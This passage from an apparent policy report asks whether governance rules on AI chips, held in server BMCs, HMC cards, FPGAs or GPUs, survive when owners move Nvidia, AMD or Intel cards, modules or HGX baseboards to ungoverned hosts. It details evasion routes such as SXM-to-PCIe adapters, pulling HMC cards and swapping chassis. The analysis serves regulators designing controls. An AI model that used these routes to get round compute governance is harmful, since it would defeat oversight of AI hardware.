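Epoch AI's data also indicate that PCIe cards provide a minority of the AI computing capacity that Nvidia sells. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the B300 chip accounts for most of that capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds that customers mostly deploy the B200 and B300 in rack-scale systems, of which the NVL72 is "overwhelmingly popular". The remaining capacity includes B200s and older modules as well as cards.

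Epoch AI's dataset cannot settle the matter, however, because it does not separate H100 cards from H100 modules, and it counts sales of the L40, a cheaper data-center card, as zero. Epoch AI cites one analyst's forecast of $2 to 3 billion in L40 sales in 2023, which would have been 5 to 8% of the roughly $39 billion Nvidia earned from data-center computing products in the financial year ending January 2024.

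The share may fall further. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* forecasts that shipments of NVL72 racks will grow by more than 50% in 2027. But Martin reports that Nvidia's sales chief for the Americas has called the RTX PRO servers the "largest scale-out opportunity" in nearly ten years at the company.

A small market share for PCIe cards is reassuring for a rule about the largest training runs, because developers prefer modules and racks for that work, where many GPUs can exchange data quickly. It is less reassuring for rules about who may run AI models at all, since a group of four H200 NVL cards has enough memory for a large model. A small share can also be a lot of hardware. Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China by October 2025, so if only 5% of them were cards, that would be 200,000. Buyers who expect to break the rule can also choose cards deliberately,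 so cards may be more common among them than in the market as a whole.

### What a governed server can do about a card

A governed BMC can restrict people who use the server but have no physical access to it. A customer who rents the server over the internet cannot pull out a card, so a power limit or an expired licence would affect that customer as the scheme intended. The BMC can also help an owner who means to comply, such as a cloud company that wants to show a regulator that its staff have kept to the agreed limits.

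The BMC can record that a card has been removed, because its next identity check should detect a missing or substituted card. If the server stays switched off, the record shows only when the card was last present. Operators also remove cards for ordinary reasons such as repair, so someone outside the company has to receive the record and ask where the card went.

Recording alone is a modest reason to build a governed BMC, because Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already inventories GPUs from the host. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that an optional service might be of limited use against smugglers. Even where Nvidia makes the service compulsory, whoever controls the operating system can remove its software agent. A BMC's record is harder for the owner to interrupt or alter.

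Neither kind of record gives the regulator any power over the card in its new host. A server-level rule for cards therefore constrains only owners who take the penalties for removal seriously.

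## Starting a single SXM or OAM module on another board

An SXM or OAM module depends on the board beneath it for the power and host connection that a PCIe card gets from a standard slot and an ordinary power cable. To run one module outside its server, an owner needs a carrier board that supplies the right voltage, powers the module up in the right sequence, connects it to the new host and leaves room for a large heatsink. Designing such a board takes skilled engineers, but it only has to be done once for each type of module. The published OAM standard contains no step in which the module checks who made the board.

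### How a module starts

The OAM specification is public, so it shows the process better than Nvidia's proprietary SXM format does. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Base Specification r2.0 v0.75* is a March 2023 draft with contributions from AMD, Intel, Meta, Supermicro and others. The Open Compute Project lists a final version from September 2023, which may differ in places. AMD's MI350X module fits the draft. AMD lists its power as 1,000 watts, the draft's maximum, with a 54-volt supply and a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link to the host.

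Two connectors on the underside of the module carry all power and signals between it and the board, including the PCIe link, up to seven fast links to other modules, and the control and management signals. The main supply is roughly 48 volts. As on a PCIe card, regulators on the module step the voltage down for the chip.

The order of events matters because a chip can start in a faulty state, or suffer damage, if signals reach it before its power does. It also has to stay in reset until its clock is steady. Engineers call the required order power sequencing. In OAM 2.0 it works as follows:

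1. The board switches on its supplies and waits until every voltage is within limits.
2. The board sends a "power good" signal, which turns on the module's own regulators.
3. While the module's internal voltages rise, the board's reference clocks begin to run.
4. Once those voltages are within limits, the module sends a "power good" signal back.
5. The board waits at least 100 milliseconds and then releases the module from reset. The module can now set up its PCIe link with the host.

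Each of these signals is a voltage on a wire. "Power good" means the supplies have settled, and it is the same signal from a server factory's board or a small workshop's. The sequence uses no secret key in either direction, so a board with the correct voltages and timing satisfies it.

Texas Instruments attributes a 100-millisecond wait in the datasheet for one of its PCIe chips to a general PCIe requirement for stable power before reset ends, so the wait of the same length here is not a hidden test either.

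The board also gives the module some fixed settings, including its position among its neighbours and the layout of the links between them. The specification lists the codes for these settings, so they identify the configuration but do not authenticate the board. They can still cause trouble for the designer of a single-module board, because some modules use them to set up their links and the published layouts are all for boards with several modules. The specification also recommends checking each module's own documentation, so the public standard alone is not enough to design a carrier board.

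The board can signal a module to reduce its power in up to three stages, and a governed HMC could use these signals to slow down an unlicensed user. But the default setting is normal power, so the module runs at full speed on a carrier board that never sends these signals.

### Whether a module could refuse an unfamiliar board

The security requirements in OAM 2.0 protect the module's firmware. The module must support secure boot, in which permanent code inside the device checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware at every start. It must also reject older firmware versions that the manufacturer has withdrawn. The draft recommends attestation but does not require it, and none of these security requirements make the module verify the board.

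A manufacturer could add such a check. The draft describes an optional connection that lets a module read the baseboard's identity memory, and firmware could refuse to run if the memory did not name an approved board. Secure boot would then make it hard for the owner to remove the check. However, identity memory is no better proof of a board's identity than of a card's. A dependable check would need a chip on the baseboard with its own secret key, and baseboards already in use may lack one.

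Some products may already have requirements beyond the standard. In a 2026 online discussion, one hobbyist wrote that second-hand AMD MI250X modules from HPE machines need something proprietary from HPE, and that nobody seemed to have worked out what. *Hpe AMD Mi250 Gpu Testing*, a post on HPE's forum, asked for the minimum equipment needed to test HPE-branded MI250 modules, and the only reply repeated the question. Neither post establishes that the modules check the board they are plugged into, and they could equally need an unusual voltage or setting.

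According to AMD, each MI250 module contains two processor chips, each with 64 GB of memory. OAM allows a module to have one or two links to the host, so a simple carrier board with one link might give access to only half of an MI250, or none of it.

### What secrecy adds for SXM modules

Nvidia does not publish an equivalent specification for the SXM socket. However, the Open Compute Project announced in *NVIDIA Contributes H100 Tensor Core-based HGX Baseboard Physical Spec to OCP* that Nvidia was sharing the physical specification of the complete eight-module baseboard so that others could develop systems around it. Server makers need to know how the whole board fits into a chassis, but not how to start one module on a different board.

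Without documents, a workshop has to learn the socket's requirements from a working system or from someone who already knows them, and it risks destroying expensive modules in the process. Nvidia also changes the socket between generations. The V100 of 2017 uses SXM2, the A100 uses SXM4 and the H100 uses SXM5. TechPowerUp noted from photographs that the H100's connectors differ from the A100's. An adapter for one generation does not fit the next, so the workshop has to repeat much of the work.

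The protection weakens sharply once somebody succeeds, because a working circuit board is easy to copy. If a workshop spent $1 million designing a board for a current module and sold 10,000 of them, secrecy would have added $100 to the price of each, which is little compared with the tens of thousands of dollars the module is worth. Prices for V100 adapters suggest such a decline. Sellers on eBay once asked between $300 and $1,000 or more for one, and by 2026 buyers were paying about $100.

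Secrecy therefore gives a regulator time after each new socket appears, and deters people who want only a few modules. It does little to stop a buyer with thousands of modules, who can pay for the design work and has spare modules to experiment on. The V100 may also have been easier to start on another board than its successors are. Several server makers built their own boards for it, so more companies knew the socket's details. Nvidia mostly supplies H100 modules on finished baseboards.

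The published OAM specification makes it quicker to design a carrier board, but the design work is still necessary. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Design Specification v1.5*, from February 2022, describes a module 165 millimetres long. The 2.0 draft lengthens the module to 170 millimetres and sets its two connectors 5 millimetres further apart, so a carrier board for the older version would not fit a module built to the newer one.

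The companies behind OAM wanted modules to be easy to exchange, so the format is poorly suited to tying a module to one server. Intel's *Habana Deep Learning Solutions Support OCP OAM Specification* gives interoperability between different suppliers' processors as the format's purpose, and Meta's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules* describes a shared design that many products could build on.

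OAM's openness may not last. Open Compute Project's *OCP-SVR-OAI-Open_Accelerator_Infrastructure* reproduces an August 2024 statement in which the OAM working group reported a clear drop in its activity. New designs were outgrowing the standard's power limits, moving to whole racks, and becoming specific to one supplier or even one customer. If the trend continues, anyone who wants to run a future module alone will face undocumented sockets from AMD and others as well as from Nvidia.

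### Which modules have run on other boards

The best evidence concerns the V100, which Oscar Molnar ran in a home desktop and described in *I Put a Datacenter GPU in My Gaming PC for £200* (2026). He connected it through an adapter, a bare circuit board that Nvidia neither makes nor supports. The V100 and the desktop's existing graphics card together ran a 27-billion-parameter language model at 32 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. *Hacking a Server-Grade NVIDIA GPU into a Home Desktop*, an account of the same project, notes that the module normally depends on specialized server hardware for power, cooling and communication. In Molnar's desktop, the adapter, a power supply and a fan replaced all of that hardware.

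A second test had the same outcome. The Tom's Hardware article *$200 'socketed' Nvidia AI GPU for servers hacked into a PCIe card* describes a YouTuber who paid about $100 for a V100 module and another $100 for an adapter, added 3D-printed cooling, and ran language models and video-recording software on the module.

A small market has formed around these boards. Readers of Hackaday's *Getting A Proprietary-Bus GPU Onto PCIe Enables Cheaper Local LLMs, For Now* (2026) reported that a module, adapter and fan together cost less than $200, while the cheapest genuine V100 card cost $300. One reader had seen many modules on eBay with the adapter already fitted, and said that sellers did not always mention it. Some buyers may therefore own a converted module without knowing it, and an inspector who sees a PCIe connector cannot assume that the device was built as a card.

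These cases show that the V100 does not need its original baseboard, HMC or server BMC to compute. But the V100 is nine years old, Nvidia's newest software no longer supports it, and few governance rules would apply to it.

The evidence for the A100 is mixed. *A100-SXM4-40GB shows in nvidia-smi but not accessible in CUDA*, a February 2025 post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes a module on an adapter in a computer with six gaming cards. Nvidia's monitoring tool listed the module with its correct name, all 40 GB of its memory and its 400-watt limit, so the module had power and a working PCIe link, and the driver had recognised it. But the tool showed an error instead of a power reading, and CUDA, the software layer that programs use to run on Nvidia GPUs, could not use the module. The post does not establish whether the adapter, the software or the module itself was at fault.

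In October 2025, Josh described an 80 GB module that somebody had converted into a card in *NVIDIA A100 (SXM4 → PCIe) won’t POST when both 8-pin PSU cables connected*. His desktop started with one power cable attached to the card but stopped during start-up with two. He suspected the cable that came with the converted module. Neither A100 post shows a completed calculation, so they are evidence only that people sell conversions and that some conversions partly work. People with problems are also more likely to post on support forums, so the two failures are weak evidence of how often A100 conversions succeed.

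For the H100, the public evidence is an advertisement. In its 2024 article *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA’s Top H100 AI GPUs*, Wccftech reported a Chinese listing for an adapter at 114 yuan, about $16, and said nobody had tested it. That is very cheap for a board that has to carry 700 watts, and the price may not cover everything a buyer would need. Readers in the discussion *You can install Nvidia's fastest AI GPU into a PCIe slot* guessed, plausibly, that buyers might want to avoid the cost of a full server or try a module before committing to one.

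There appears to be no public demonstration of a single AMD or Intel module computing on a third-party carrier board either. The documents for one Intel product are encouraging, though. Supermicro's *PCIe Interface* shows that the HL-325L, the OAM version of Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator, follows OAM 2.0 and appears to the host as an ordinary PCIe device. If some of its 16 PCIe lanes fail, it falls back to eight, four, two or one, so a carrier board with imperfect wiring might still provide a slower link.

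| Module | Public evidence by December 2026 | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (SXM2) | Several people ran AI models on third-party adapters | Full demonstration |
| Nvidia A100 (SXM4) | The driver recognised one converted module, and a desktop started with another | Partial start, no computation |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM5) | An adapter was on sale in China | An offer, no test |
| AMD MI250 (OAM) | Would-be users asked for help | No demonstration |
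| Intel Gaudi 3 (OAM) | The documents describe a standard PCIe device | Plausible in principle |

The lack of demonstrations for newer modules is only weak evidence that they are hard to move. Until recently an H100 cost too much for hobbyists to risk on a cheap adapter, and a company that did this to escape a rule would have good reason to keep quiet. Firms that repair or resell modules also need a way to test them one at a time, so private test boards probably exist. Policy designers should assume that a capable workshop can run a current module alone, though this is unproven. Governments could settle the question by paying a laboratory to try it with each module a rule would cover.

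### Power and cooling

An OAM 2.0 module takes its main power at 44 to 59.5 volts, but a desktop computer's power supply delivers 12 volts. The earlier version 1.5 allowed modules of up to 350 watts to run from 12 volts. The owner of a newer module needs either a separate supply, like those used in servers and telephone exchanges, or a carrier board that converts the voltage. The supply must also handle short peaks. In the draft's example, a module that averages 1,000 watts can draw twice its rated power for up to 20 microseconds and one and a half times for up to 5 milliseconds. A supply that just covers the average could shut down in the middle of a calculation.

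Almost all of this electricity becomes heat, and modules produce more of it than cards. The University of Tübingen (2026) lists the A100 at 400 watts as a module and 250 to 300 watts as a card. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU* lists the H100 module at 700 watts, twice as much as Nvidia's original H100 card.

The OAM 2.0 draft allows 1,000 watts per module but puts the practical limit of air cooling near 600 watts in a typical eight-module system. Above that, it recommends methods such as liquid cooling. Better heatsinks have raised the limit since version 1.5, which recommended air cooling only up to 450 watts. The limit also depends on the chassis. Nvidia's DGX H100 cools eight 700-watt modules with air, using a tall case and powerful fans.

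A single module is easier to cool than one of eight because it gets fresh air from the room. In a typical server, air passes over one row of modules and is already warm when it reaches the second. At the draft's recommended ratio of airflow to power, a 1,000-watt module still needs about 75 litres of air per second, which warms by about 11°C on the way through. Moving that much air takes strong, noisy fans and a duct that forces it through the heatsink, and the room needs a way to get rid of a kilowatt of heat.

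Liquid cooling works better but needs more parts. At best, the draft's reference cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it, keeps the top of a 1,000-watt chip package 20°C hotter than the incoming coolant. A competent technician can assemble the pump, hoses and radiator for one module, but thousands of modules need the plumbing of a liquid-cooled data center.

An owner with weaker cooling can run the module more slowly. OAM suppliers are supposed to provide a tool for capping the module's power from the host, so no management controller is needed. If the module overheats dangerously, it should shut off its own internal supplies, as some PCIe cards do.

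Many OAM modules leave the surface of the chip exposed under the heatsink, and uneven pressure can damage it. An owner moving an air-cooled module can avoid this risk by leaving the heatsink on. Replacing a cold plate with an air heatsink exposes the chip, and the owner may break some modules before learning to do it well.

The connectors also wear out. The OAM draft rates them for 100 insertions, which is ample for a module that normally stays in one place for years. The limit could matter if a fail-closed design made owners return each module to a governed server every day. They would then plug each module in twice a day and reach the rated life after 50 days, although connectors often outlast their ratings.

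### What a module loses without its neighbours

On a simple carrier board, a module has only its PCIe link to the host, without the direct links to other accelerators. The more often the accelerators need to exchange data, the more this loss matters.

In the most common form of training, each accelerator holds a copy of the model and works on a different part of the data. After each step it has a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each parameter of the model should change. The accelerators have to average their gradients before starting the next step.

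Take a model with 3 billion parameters, whose gradients fill 6 GB at two bytes per number. In the usual method, the accelerators first add up their gradients piece by piece and then pass the finished pieces around. With eight accelerators, each one sends seven eighths of the data in each of the two rounds:

2 × 7/8 × 6 GB = 10.5 GB

It also receives 10.5 GB. Sending and receiving can happen at the same time, so the time needed is 10.5 GB divided by the connection's speed in one direction.

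Manufacturers often advertise a link's bandwidth as the sum of both directions. IT Creations' *Nvidia H100 SXM5 GPU* lists 900 GB per second for NVLink on the H100, which is 450 each way. The University of Tübingen's figures for the A100 are 600 GB per second for NVLink and 64 for its PCIe 4.0 link, or 300 and 32 each way. PCIe 5.0 is twice as fast as PCIe 4.0. AMD's MI350X has seven links, each with 153 GB per second in both directions combined, for a total of about 535 each way.

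| Connection | Speed each way | Time to average 6 GB of gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links on AMD's MI350X | 535 GB/s | 0.020 s |
| NVLink on the H100 | 450 GB/s | 0.023 s |
| NVLink on the A100 | 300 GB/s | 0.035 s |
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | 64 GB/s | 0.16 s |
| PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes | 32 GB/s | 0.33 s |
| Network at 100 gigabits per second | 12.5 GB/s | 0.84 s |

These times are minimums, because real connections are slower than their advertised speeds. The PCIe rows also assume that all eight modules are attached to one host, each with a full link. That takes 128 PCIe lanes, which a large two-processor server can provide but a desktop cannot. If each module is in its own desktop, the network row applies.

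Without NVLink, an H100 takes seven times as long for the exchange, but the whole training step slows down by much less. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If each H100 processes 16,384 tokens per step at 40% of its peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the arithmetic takes 0.75 seconds. Adding the exchange brings the step to 0.77 seconds with NVLink and 0.91 seconds with PCIe 5.0, which is 18% longer. Training software can start sending the first gradients while it is still computing the rest, which could eliminate most of this delay. With only 2,048 tokens per step, the arithmetic takes 0.09 seconds, and the step takes more than twice as long with PCIe as with NVLink.

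Connecting modules over PCIe instead of NVLink slows training more for larger models. A model with 70 billion parameters is too big to train on one H100, so developers often split every layer across eight modules, which then have to combine their partial results four times per layer in each training step. If the model has 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, and processes 16,384 tokens per step, each module sends about 150 GB per step. This takes 0.33 seconds over NVLink and 2.3 seconds over PCIe 5.0, while the arithmetic takes 2.2 seconds. The modules mostly wait during the exchange, because each layer needs the combined result of the one before, so a step takes about 80% longer over PCIe than over NVLink. Developers can divide the model in other ways that send less data, but these cause other delays and require more software work.

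Running a finished model (inference) is much less demanding if the model fits on one module. The host sends the model's parameters over PCIe once, when the program starts. A 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes 140 GB, which fits in the MI350X's 288 GB of memory. Loading it takes at least 2.2 seconds over a full PCIe 5.0 link, or about 35 seconds over a single lane. The module might then run for weeks without loading it again.

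After that, the module works within its own memory. To produce each token for a single user, it reads all 140 GB of parameters, which takes about 17 milliseconds at the MI350X's 8 terabytes per second. The PCIe link carries the user's text in and the new token out, a few bytes at a time. The carrier board doesn't slow the memory or the processor, so with enough power and cooling, the module produces text almost as fast as it did in its original server.

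Some models that do not fit on one module also run well over PCIe. Molnar's model was spread across two GPUs with no direct link between them. If the software gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, as such programs commonly do, only the first block's output has to cross to the other GPU, which is roughly 10 kilobytes per token for a model of that size. At 32 tokens per second, PCIe would carry about a third of a megabyte per second, a tiny fraction of its capacity.

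As with PCIe cards, the weaker links hinder large training runs much more than inference. An owner who wants to keep the fast links can move the whole eight-module baseboard instead.

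## Moving a whole HGX baseboard to another chassis

Moving eight SXM modules together on their HGX baseboard is easier than moving one module on its own. A single module needs a carrier board that Nvidia does not make, and it loses its NVLink connections. The baseboard already has the necessary power circuits and switches, and Nvidia designed it to fit into chassis that other companies build. An owner who moves the whole board must find a suitable chassis but does not have to design any electronics.

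The HGX baseboard integrates its eight modules with one another much more than with the server, so the hardware may be easier to move to another server than policy designers might expect from how heavily integrated it is.

### What is on the Hopper baseboard

The fullest public description of an HGX baseboard is *HGX Form Factor Specification* (Norton and Ober, 2022), an early draft that Nvidia gave to the Open Compute Project. It covers the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The board carries eight SXM modules with their heatsinks and four NVSwitch chips. It measures about 55 by 42 centimetres, is 15 centimetres high and weighs about 32 kilograms.

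The board draws up to 6,860 watts at 48 to 54 volts. Eight GPUs at 700 watts each account for 5,600 watts, which leaves 1,260 watts for the switches and everything else. At 54 volts, the full load draws about 127 amperes.

Each GPU has its own 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link to the host. A narrower PCIe link lets the host configure the NVSwitch chips. The management connections are much slower: a USB link to the HMC, a single PCIe 2.0 lane to an FPGA (a chip whose circuits the manufacturer can reconfigure after production), and two of the two-wire buses that BMCs use to read sensors.

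A Hopper baseboard keeps all the NVLink connections between its GPUs when it is moved to another chassis, so the owner avoids the slower training that comes with moving modules individually. In the two previous generations, according to Nvidia's guide to its Fabric Manager software, NVLink could also join two baseboards into a 16-GPU system, and separating the two boards would have broken the links between them. Nvidia dropped this option with the H100.

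### A board made for other companies' chassis

Norton and Ober describe the HGX baseboard as a part for an "adopter", a company that designs a tray and chassis around the board. The adopter can use a standard 19-inch rack or an Open Compute Project rack. The specification gives the board's dimensions, mounting points, connectors and electrical limits. The Open Compute Project says Nvidia's contribution also included drawings and a full list of the board's input and output connections.

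Nvidia had commercial reasons to make the board easy to adopt. According to Norton and Ober, most of the world's large server manufacturers were building HGX systems by 2022, and hundreds of thousands of these systems were in production. Norton and Ober also wanted makers of other accelerators to be able to use the same chassis. This increases the number of machines that could accept a board removed from a governed server.

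The strongest evidence that a baseboard can move to another chassis comes from repair manuals. Server makers treat the board as a replaceable part so that owners don't have to scrap a whole server when the board fails. Lenovo's *Remove the GPU baseboard* describes the job for a server with B200 GPUs, the generation after Hopper. It calls for a trained technician, a second person and a lift that can support 181 kilograms, because a large section of the server has to come out first. This is much more work than removing a PCIe card, but an ordinary data-center repair team has the skills and equipment to do it.

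Dell (2024) likewise offers technicians a video on replacing the H100 board in its PowerEdge XE9680 server. Another video covers replacing an A100 GPU in the same model, so Dell has used one server design for two generations of GPUs. A particular XE9680 may still not be ready for both boards, since the power supplies, cooling parts and firmware may differ.

These procedures show that a board can work in a chassis it did not come with, at least within one server model. A board moved between two makers' servers is less certain to work. The connectors should match, but the cables, mounting parts and BMC firmware may not, and there appears to be no public test of such a move. An owner can avoid the problem by finding an ungoverned server of the same model.

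Empty chassis are uncommon, however. Server makers normally sell the chassis with a baseboard inside, so the owner has to find a chassis whose own board has failed, order an empty one from a cooperative server maker, or buy a complete server and set its board aside. The supply of chassis therefore limits how many boards an owner can move, even though each move is fairly simple.

### What the new host must supply

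The requirements below are for a Hopper board. "Public" means anyone can find the information or buy the part. "Restricted" means some details are in documents Nvidia reserves for its partners.

| Requirement | What the board needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mounting | A tray that fits its screws and connectors | Public |
| Power | Up to 6,860 W at 48 to 54 V | Limits public, guidance on power supplies restricted |
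| Cooling | Enough air, entering at 5 to 40°C | Left to the chassis designer |
| PCIe links | Eight 16-lane links for the GPUs and one two-lane link for the switches | Connections public, layout advice restricted |
| Clocks and resets | Ordinary PCIe clock and reset signals | Public |
| Management connection | USB, two-wire buses and one PCIe lane | Connections public, Nvidia's full management specification restricted |
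| Software | GPU driver and Fabric Manager | Public |
| HMC | A working controller on the board | Unknown whether the GPUs need it |

The power and clock requirements contain nothing secret. Norton and Ober allow power to come through cables from any source, including an ordinary 54-volt supply or a busbar, the metal rail that distributes power in some racks. The default clock and reset arrangement is the same as on the A100 board, so server makers could reuse that part of their designs.

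The PCIe links are also standard, but the eight GPU links use 128 lanes. A host with fewer lanes can put PCIe switches between the GPUs and the CPUs. Lenovo's B200 server has a separate removable unit for its PCIe switches. Norton and Ober refer designers to Nvidia's HGX Platform Design Guide for advice on arranging these links, but the guide does not appear to be public. Details of suitable power supplies are on NVOnline, Nvidia's portal for partners. Nvidia's *Collateral References* lists the management specification for the Hopper board only by its NVOnline number.

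Cooling is the hardest item for someone building a host from scratch. Norton and Ober give no design for it, because it depends on the chassis, the fans and the room. At the ratio of airflow to power recommended for OAM modules, 6,860 watts would need about 500 litres of air per second. The fans also have to speed up quickly enough when the load rises. In the overheating H100 servers that vineethac described, the BMC was still using an old fan curve, the table that sets fan speed for each temperature, so the fans sped up too slowly and the GPUs passed 87°C. Even a chassis of the right model can therefore need some adjustment before it cools a newly fitted board properly.

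The restricted documents are much less of an obstacle to buying a host than to designing one. A chassis that a server maker built for the H100 board already meets the board's power, cooling and PCIe requirements, and its BMC can already communicate with the HMC. Secrecy slows a workshop trying to start a single SXM module, but it does little to help a regulator here, because Nvidia has shared the necessary information with every company that makes HGX servers.

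Norton and Ober don't mention the board checking the chassis's identity. Their document is mainly about size, connectors and power, so the firmware could include a check that they don't describe. But this check would make repairs harder, because a technician would have to pair each replacement board with its server.

### What happens without Fabric Manager

A Hopper board depends more on Fabric Manager, which sets up the NVLink network, than on any other host software. According to Nvidia, if Fabric Manager stops on an H100 system, running jobs continue but new jobs fail to launch, unless the system is in persistence mode, a driver setting that keeps GPUs initialized between jobs. In that mode, new jobs still launch until someone resets the GPUs.

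If one of the four NVSwitch chips is unavailable, the GPUs cannot finish registering with the NVLink network, and programs fail to launch. In the A100 generation, an administrator could set the system to continue after losing a switch, with five sixths of the usual bandwidth. But if a GPU fails to start, Fabric Manager ignores it and connects the others, so an owner who damages one module during a move can still use the remaining seven.

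These dependencies tie the modules to their switches and to Nvidia's Fabric Manager software, but not to a particular server. The switches move with the board. Fabric Manager is available from Nvidia's online software repository and comes preinstalled on DGX systems, Nvidia's own servers. Lenovo's *NVIDIA GPU Driver Install on RHEL 9.5* describes installing it as an ordinary package along with the driver on eight-GPU HGX machines. Fabric Manager checks that the driver version is compatible, but Nvidia's guide doesn't mention a server check or a licence.

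Nvidia could require authorization before Fabric Manager runs. That would have little effect on boards already in use, because their owners have working copies of the current version. It could matter more for a new generation of boards, which needs new software from the start, but Fabric Manager would still run on a host that the owner controls.

Fabric Manager is needed to use the GPUs on the board as a group, but a single GPU can also work without it if its NVLink connections are disabled. Cloud companies sometimes divide an H100 system among customers by assigning each GPU to a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. For this setup, Nvidia instructs them in its guide to disable each GPU's NVLink connections, and it requires Fabric Manager only in virtual machines with more than one GPU.

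### Whether the GPUs need the HMC

No public source establishes whether the GPUs on an HGX baseboard will start and compute without the HMC. Norton and Ober describe the HMC as having a USB connection, but they devote only two sentences to management as a whole. The restricted specification would probably answer the question.

The available evidence suggests that a short interruption does no harm. Nvidia mentions only a brief gap in the board's readings when the HMC restarts. Its firmware notes for DGX H100 systems also list a management fault, fixed in early 2024, in which the server BMC occasionally could not detect the HMC after the BMC restarted. The notes mention no effect on the GPUs, but the HMC may have kept working during these faults.

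Both cases differ from starting the board without an HMC, because the controller might perform a task only at power-on, such as checking firmware or releasing the GPUs from reset. A server maker with a spare board could test whether it starts without the HMC in an afternoon, by removing the HMC and trying to run a job. A government considering putting a rule in the HMC should commission that test before anything else, and repeat it for each hardware generation.

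### Where a rule would have to be

A rule in the server's BMC stays with the old server when the baseboard is moved, and the new server's BMC can manage the board without that rule. The rule therefore protects an expensive HGX baseboard no better than a single PCIe card, except that servers that can host the baseboard are scarcer.

A rule in the HMC would move with the board and still apply in a chassis from any maker. The scheme would need Nvidia's help, and Nvidia could distribute the rule in a routine update. On DGX H100 and H200 systems, Nvidia requires owners to update the firmware for the whole GPU tray rather than for single components. An owner who wanted the latest GPU fixes would therefore have to accept a new HMC rule too, but one who planned to break the rule could stop updating.

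This option has a serious weakness because the HMC is on a small plug-in card that a technician can remove from the board. Lenovo's *Install the HMC card* covers boards with H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, and Dell's video shows the same part being replaced in the XE9680. Lenovo tells technicians who are replacing a B200 baseboard to move the HMC card to the new board, so a card from one board evidently works on another of the same type.

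An owner could therefore still move the baseboard without the governed HMC. If the GPUs run without an HMC, the owner only has to remove the card. Otherwise, the owner has to find a card without the rule, perhaps from a board outside the scheme or a spare-parts dealer. Either way, the eight modules keep their NVLink connections, so the owner avoids the main drawback of removing individual modules. A rule in the HMC is secure only if something else on the board, preferably the GPUs, will not work without an approved HMC. The published accelerator profile does not require this fail-closed design.

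The FPGA may be a better place for a rule than a controller that only collects readings, because it is closer to the start-up process. Norton and Ober show that it reads the setting that determines how the board distributes PCIe clocks and resets. If it also controls the reset signals, a rule there could keep the GPUs from starting. The specification does not establish whether it does, or whether the FPGA is soldered to the board. If it is soldered, an owner who wants to get rid of it has to move the modules to another baseboard.

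Even then, the owner might not lose NVLink. In Lenovo's repair procedure, the technician takes all eight GPU modules off the old B200 baseboard before lifting it out, presumably to put them on the new one. Somebody who obtained a baseboard without the rule could do the same, and the modules would have the same kind of switches and links as before. A rule fixed to the baseboard therefore depends on control over spare baseboards. These are easier to control than chassis, because many companies make chassis but only Nvidia supplies HGX baseboards. Nvidia could, for example, require a faulty board in return for each replacement. This would not cover boards already sold, including those left over from servers whose GPUs have failed.

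| Location of the rule | When the owner moves the baseboard | What else defeats the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Server BMC | Stays behind | No further step needed |
| HMC card | Travels along | Leaving the card behind or replacing it |
| FPGA, if soldered to the board | Travels along | Moving the modules to another baseboard |
| GPU | Travels along | Breaking the GPU's own security |

Rules further down the table are harder to leave behind when hardware is moved, and they require more help from Nvidia. If Nvidia cooperates enough to put a rule in the HMC, a regulator should ask whether it would also write one for the GPU, where the rule would remain in force after every kind of move.

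### The Universal Baseboard for AMD and Intel modules

OAM modules have their own shared baseboard design, the Universal Baseboard. Meta described plans for it when the companies behind OAM published their first module specification. The Open Compute Project released version 1.0 in June 2020 and version 1.5 in February 2022. For version 2.0, Open Compute Project members decided to bring the design as close as possible to Nvidia's HGX specification, with the same dimensions, power delivery, host connections and management connections. Norton and Ober expected version 2.0 to include everything in the HGX specification and add to it.

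The aim was to let a server maker use one chassis design for boards from several accelerator companies. This also increases the number of possible hosts. A chassis made for an AMD board might accept a Hopper board with modest changes, and a rule that covered only servers sold with Nvidia boards would not cover that chassis. The possibility is theoretical, since shared connectors and voltages do not ensure that the BMC's firmware will recognise the other company's board or that the air ducts will suit its heatsinks.

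According to *GPU Profiles for Hyperscale Use Cases*, by Sathappan, Ramachandran and Wu, a Universal Baseboard has an "accelerator management controller", the general name for what Nvidia calls the HMC. A rule in that controller would therefore move with an AMD or Intel board too. AMD does not appear to publish a specification for its eight-module board, so it is unclear whether the controller is also on a removable card.

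Unlike Nvidia's design, the OAM layouts that Meta presented link the modules directly. In one of them, each of the eight modules has one link to each of the other seven. Such a board needs no switch chips, so the host has none to configure. The modules appear to the host as separate devices. Supermicro's documentation for Intel's Gaudi 3 shows eight modules on one board, each with its own address on the host's PCIe network.

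Because the Universal Baseboard design is open, companies other than the accelerator's designer can build it. A server maker could put a governed controller on its own board without waiting for AMD or Intel. But another company could build a board without the controller, and an owner could move eight modules onto it and keep the direct links between them, if the new board supported that type of module. A regulator could not rely on a single supplier to control the spare boards, whereas it might be able to with Nvidia's.

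### B200, B300 and Rubin

Nvidia has kept the eight-GPU baseboard through later generations. It lists the HGX B200 and HGX B300 as shipping and has announced a successor, the HGX Rubin NVL8. All three connect eight SXM modules on one board with NVLink. The links have become faster, which makes it more attractive to keep the board whole. Each B200 or B300 GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second over NVLink, counting both directions, and Nvidia's preliminary figure for Rubin is 3.6 terabytes per second.

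The B200 and B300 boards have two NVSwitch chips instead of four. The switches no longer appear to the host as PCIe devices. The host reaches them through a ConnectX-7 on the baseboard, a chip that Nvidia also sells as a network adapter. The host also has to run the NVLink Subnet Manager alongside Fabric Manager to set the routes through the switches. Both programs come from the same public repository as before. The host needs Linux kernel 5.17 or later, or a set of patches from Nvidia. Setting up the host takes a little more work than before, but the board is still not tied to a server.

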